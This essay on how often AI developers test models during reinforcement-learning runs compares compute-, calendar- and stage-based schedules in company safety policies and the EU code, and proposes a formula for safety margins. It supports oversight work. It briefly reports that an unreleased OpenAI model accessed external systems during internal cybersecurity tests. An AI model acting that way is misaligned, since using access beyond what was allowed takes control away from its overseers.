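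Restarting the dense schedule whenever the training data or the reward changes is sensible, but it would not have helped there, because the 450 flat steps came after such a change, when the team switched from partial credit back to a pass-or-fail reward. Limiting the delay in noticing a late jump requires a maximum gap between tests. A maximum of 50 steps would keep the delay to 50 steps or less, and would raise the number of tests over 2,000 steps from 24 to about 50.

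### Letting the model's behaviour set the schedule

The training program can monitor a model's behaviour without running a test, because it already has every rollout. It can track the rollouts' length and entropy, how many end in an answer and how many contain code. A sudden change in any of these could trigger an extra test.

Such a trigger would have worked early in the best-known runs. In the single-problem run, the share of MATH-500 responses with a boxed answer rose from 59.6% to 83.6% by step 20 and to 97.4% by step 60, and the score rose over the same intervals. In most of Shao and colleagues' runs, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within 15 steps, so a monitor that counted Python programs would have detected the change well before step 50.

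The same signals are misleading later in the single-problem run. After about step 1,300, responses to the wind problem became much longer and their entropy rose. Words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" also became more common in answers to test problems. A trigger based on any of these changes would probably have fired, but the MATH-500 score rose by only 1.8 points between steps 1,300 and 1,860. In total, the score rose by 4.2 points after step 60, while the share of boxed answers fell slightly, to 94.2%.

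A developer can tolerate a trigger that fires too often, because extra tests of an unchanged model waste only some computing, while missing a rise defeats the purpose of testing. An ability that develops without visible signs is a harder problem. Rewards on the HAS puzzles were almost all zero for hundreds of steps. A finer measure, such as the share of test cases each program passed, might have helped, but on the harder PREPEND puzzles that share rose and full solutions never followed. Developers can therefore use triggers to test earlier than scheduled, but it isn't safe to skip a scheduled test because no trigger has fired.

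### Finding the ability before training starts

A strong objection to this arithmetic is that much of the early rise may come from a flawed starting measurement. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model often failed to finish its answers, and training with a reward for format alone raised its score to about 65%. If the developer had first found a good prompt, there would have been a smaller jump to detect.

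On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the apparent gain shrinks from 28.2 points to 3.8 when the starting prompt includes the wind problem. Two independent tests can reliably detect only differences of at least 6 points, so tests before and after the whole run could miss the change.

The same prompt accounts for less of the smaller model's improvement. It brings the model to 59.0%, which the run reaches with a plain prompt at about step 33, and the run gains almost 11 more points by step 60. Nobody has published scores for the intermediate checkpoints with the example in the prompt, so the true curve for a well-prompted model is unknown. If it rose steadily from 59.0% to 69.8% over the first 60 steps, testing every 33 steps would keep consecutive scores within 6 points of each other.

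Elicitation before training is therefore worth a good deal of effort, and it may save more tests than any checkpoint schedule. But the result depends on which prompts are tried. With only the first of Alibaba's four worked examples in the prompt, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 34.6%, slightly less than with no example. A developer who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that prompting could not raise the score. The search for a prompt also needs its own set of problems, because the best of many prompts tried on MATH-500 will score higher there than it would on new problems.

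A prompt also cannot reveal an ability that the model does not yet have. The model that later mastered the HAS puzzles had no successes to elicit beforehand. A model's score under its best prompt may also be a poor guide to how it will respond to training. Mao and colleagues' checkpoints suggest this, since some had equal scores but very different gains, although better prompts might have separated some of them. A short trial run of reinforcement learning would test the response to training more directly, but this form of elicitation takes more compute than prompting, perhaps too much to repeat often for a large model.

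Elicitation works best for catching quick gains, which mostly come from abilities the model already has. Frequent testing is still needed to catch later gains that build more slowly.

### Rules based on computing

The companies that train the largest models have mostly set testing intervals in other units. For several years the usual one was effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations at every twofold increase. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic chose a fourfold increase, with a three-month limit in 2023 that it later relaxed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies' safety practices, describes the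 later version as requiring full testing after either a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning.

None of these multiples would have led to a test during the single-problem run. Even a twofold rule requires a test only after total computing has grown by 100%. In the first 60 steps, the model wrote at most 189 million tokens. If each took twice as much computing as a token of pretraining, because the model has to write it and then learn from it, those steps would add about 0.04% to the total for a model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. The full 2,000 steps would add about 1.3%.

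Larger budgets for reinforcement learning change this less than one might expect. If training after pretraining took 30% of the compute for OpenAI's o3, the top of Nathan Lambert's guess, then the model's total compute was 1.43 times its pretraining compute, which is still below the strictest of the three multiples.

Effective compute could in principle account for an improvement that took little computing, because it counts a better training method as extra computing. But a rule that requires a test after a fourfold increase in effective compute is circular, because someone must first measure how much the model has improved to know that the increase has happened.

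A developer could apply the multiple to the reinforcement learning alone. Testing at every fourfold increase in steps would mean testing at steps 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, but the model gains about 20 points between steps 16 and 64. A multiple of 1.3 gives the dense schedule described earlier. So the unit is usable if the developer restarts the count when reinforcement learning begins and uses a multiple much smaller than the companies' figures.

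### Rules based on the calendar and on stages of development

Anthropic now times its reporting by the calendar and by its own judgement of how capable a model is. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's released models and some that it uses internally. It also requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. If Anthropic finds that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed earlier ones, the analysis is due within 30 days of that finding. The policy does not tie the timing of reports or analyses to a multiple of compute.

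These are deadlines for publishing, and Anthropic may test much more often than it reports. If they were testing intervals, they would be far too long to follow a training run. Shao and colleagues' 300-step runs took about 24 hours each, so about 90 of them could run back to back in three months. Most of the gains appeared in the first 50 steps, or roughly the first four hours.

A calendar limit is better suited to improvements that accumulate outside any single run, such as better prompts and tools. It also roughly matches the old compute rule over whole model generations. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which computing and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, close to the six-month limit. Both rules would space tests sensibly between model generations, but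 the changes in these experiments happened within a day.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties checks to stages of development. It requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external release. For later versions, Google compares checkpoints with the last fully assessed one "upon the completion of a post-training run". The comparison uses general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin, and Google may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The framework also allows more frequent tests if progress is too fast for the existing safety buffer.

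Comparing a model with the last fully assessed version prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed. A check at the end of the run would also have caught the rise from 36% to 74%, whenever it happened, before anyone outside the company could use the model. Such a check may be all a developer needs for decisions about release.

Testing a model only after training is not enough for risks that arise during training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026. The company then tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and began another revision of its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned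 behaviour "throughout all of training". Evidence of how a model tends to behave differs from a measure of what it can do, but both must come from checkpoints within the run to affect the rest of it.

Rules that require evaluations only after large training runs can miss improvements made with less training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the 2025 version of the framework, argues for automated evaluations that can run more often, because advances in reasoning let the company improve models without major new training. The small-budget experiments support that argument, at least for the models they cover.

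### The European code

The European Union lets companies choose the unit. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. This threshold determines which models the rules cover and doesn't affect how often developers test them.

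Under the code, a company runs lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing available when the model runs, or the tools and permissions the model has, and it must describe and justify its choice. The lighter evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the standard for full ones, but their results can lead to a full assessment. The company must in any case complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

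Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* reproduces a more specific list of milestones, which seems to come from an earlier draft of the code. The milestones include every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, points during or after a phase of reinforcement learning, and set levels of training loss or test performance. The list also includes a suggestion to use automated benchmarks that could identify increases in capability in real time. The milestones within reinforcement learning and those based on performance fit the evidence best. The final code permits both kinds but doesn't require them, so a company could still choose a compute multiple that is never reached during reinforcement learning. It would then have to explain why that was adequate.

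METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has written an example of how a company might comply. The example combines trigger points with a requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation, so that tests don't underestimate the model. Trigger points alone aren't enough, because a well-timed test with a poor prompt would have scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B 24 points below what it could achieve with one worked example.

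The table shows the results each rule would have given for the single-problem run on the smaller model, again assuming a steady rise within each interval.

| Testing rule | Tests during the run | Largest rise between neighbouring tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2×, 4× or 6× in total computing | None | The whole gain, 38 points |
| Every three or six months | None, unless the date happens to fall within the run | Up to the whole gain |
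| Start and end of each run | None in between | 38 points |
| Every 4× in reinforcement-learning steps | Steps 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 | About 20 points |
| Every 20 steps | 99 | 18 points |
| Every 1.3× in steps, from step 7 | 22 | About 6 points |

### Turning the spacing into a safety margin

A developer who cannot test often can instead set the alarm lower. Google's framework has "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next assessment. The European code asks for a safety margin that takes account of later improvements and of tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. Neither gives a formula, but a simple one follows from the calculation above. If a score can rise by at most $r$ points per step and the tests are $s$ steps apart, the alarm should be below the critical level by at least

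$$m = r s + 2\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of a single score, about 2.2 points on 500 problems.

At the early rate of 0.89 points per step, testing every 7 steps requires a margin of about 11 points, and testing every 20 steps requires about 22. If the model is tested only before and after the run, the first term becomes the whole possible gain, 38 points, and the margin is about 42. To enforce a limit of 70%, the alarm would then have to go off at 28%. The untrained model already scores 36%, so the alarm would go off before training began.

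Better elicitation also reduces the margin. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a developer who tests only before and after the run would need a margin of about 33 points with the plain prompt, but about 8 with the wind problem in the starting prompt. However, developers know $r$, or the total possible gain, only after similar runs, so any figure for a new kind of training or a new ability is partly a guess.

### From small mathematics models to frontier runs

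Safety policies should not use the figure of 7 steps, because the amount of training in a step varies between runs. Each step in the single-problem run used 1,024 rollouts and eight updates, while Mao and colleagues used four rollouts per step and Bansal and colleagues used 16,384. Seven steps could be a minor adjustment at one company and a substantial part of the run at another.

There is also good reason to expect a smaller early jump in a frontier model, because such models have usually had a lot of training in answering questions before a new run begins. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had also been trained this way, and it gained only 1.2 points on MATH-500 from training on the single problem. Khatri and colleagues' smooth curves for the much larger Llama 4 Scout also suggest a smaller jump, but they provide little evidence about the start of a run.

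Model size alone might work in the other direction. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, and conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. If that holds well beyond 8 billion weights, a frontier model could have more hidden ability for training to bring out. The problem of an unfamiliar answer format may also recur whenever developers give the model a new tool or kind of task.

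Long tasks make abrupt changes more likely. Suppose a task has 20 parts, and the model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each part 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. If it succeeds at each part 95% of the time, it completes the task $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. A 5-point rise in success on each part therefore triples the success rate on the whole task. A schedule built around 6-point changes would allow a rise of that size between two tests. Many abilities that worry developers, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, have this structure. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the effect may be weaker in practice, but a schedule based on short questions could still be too sparse for long tasks.

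The method of calculation applies more widely than the result, which comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a problem about wind on a sail. A developer can get a value of $r$ for its own models and training methods by saving checkpoints every few steps during one large run, testing them afterwards with its best prompts, and finding the fastest rise in each ability it tracks.
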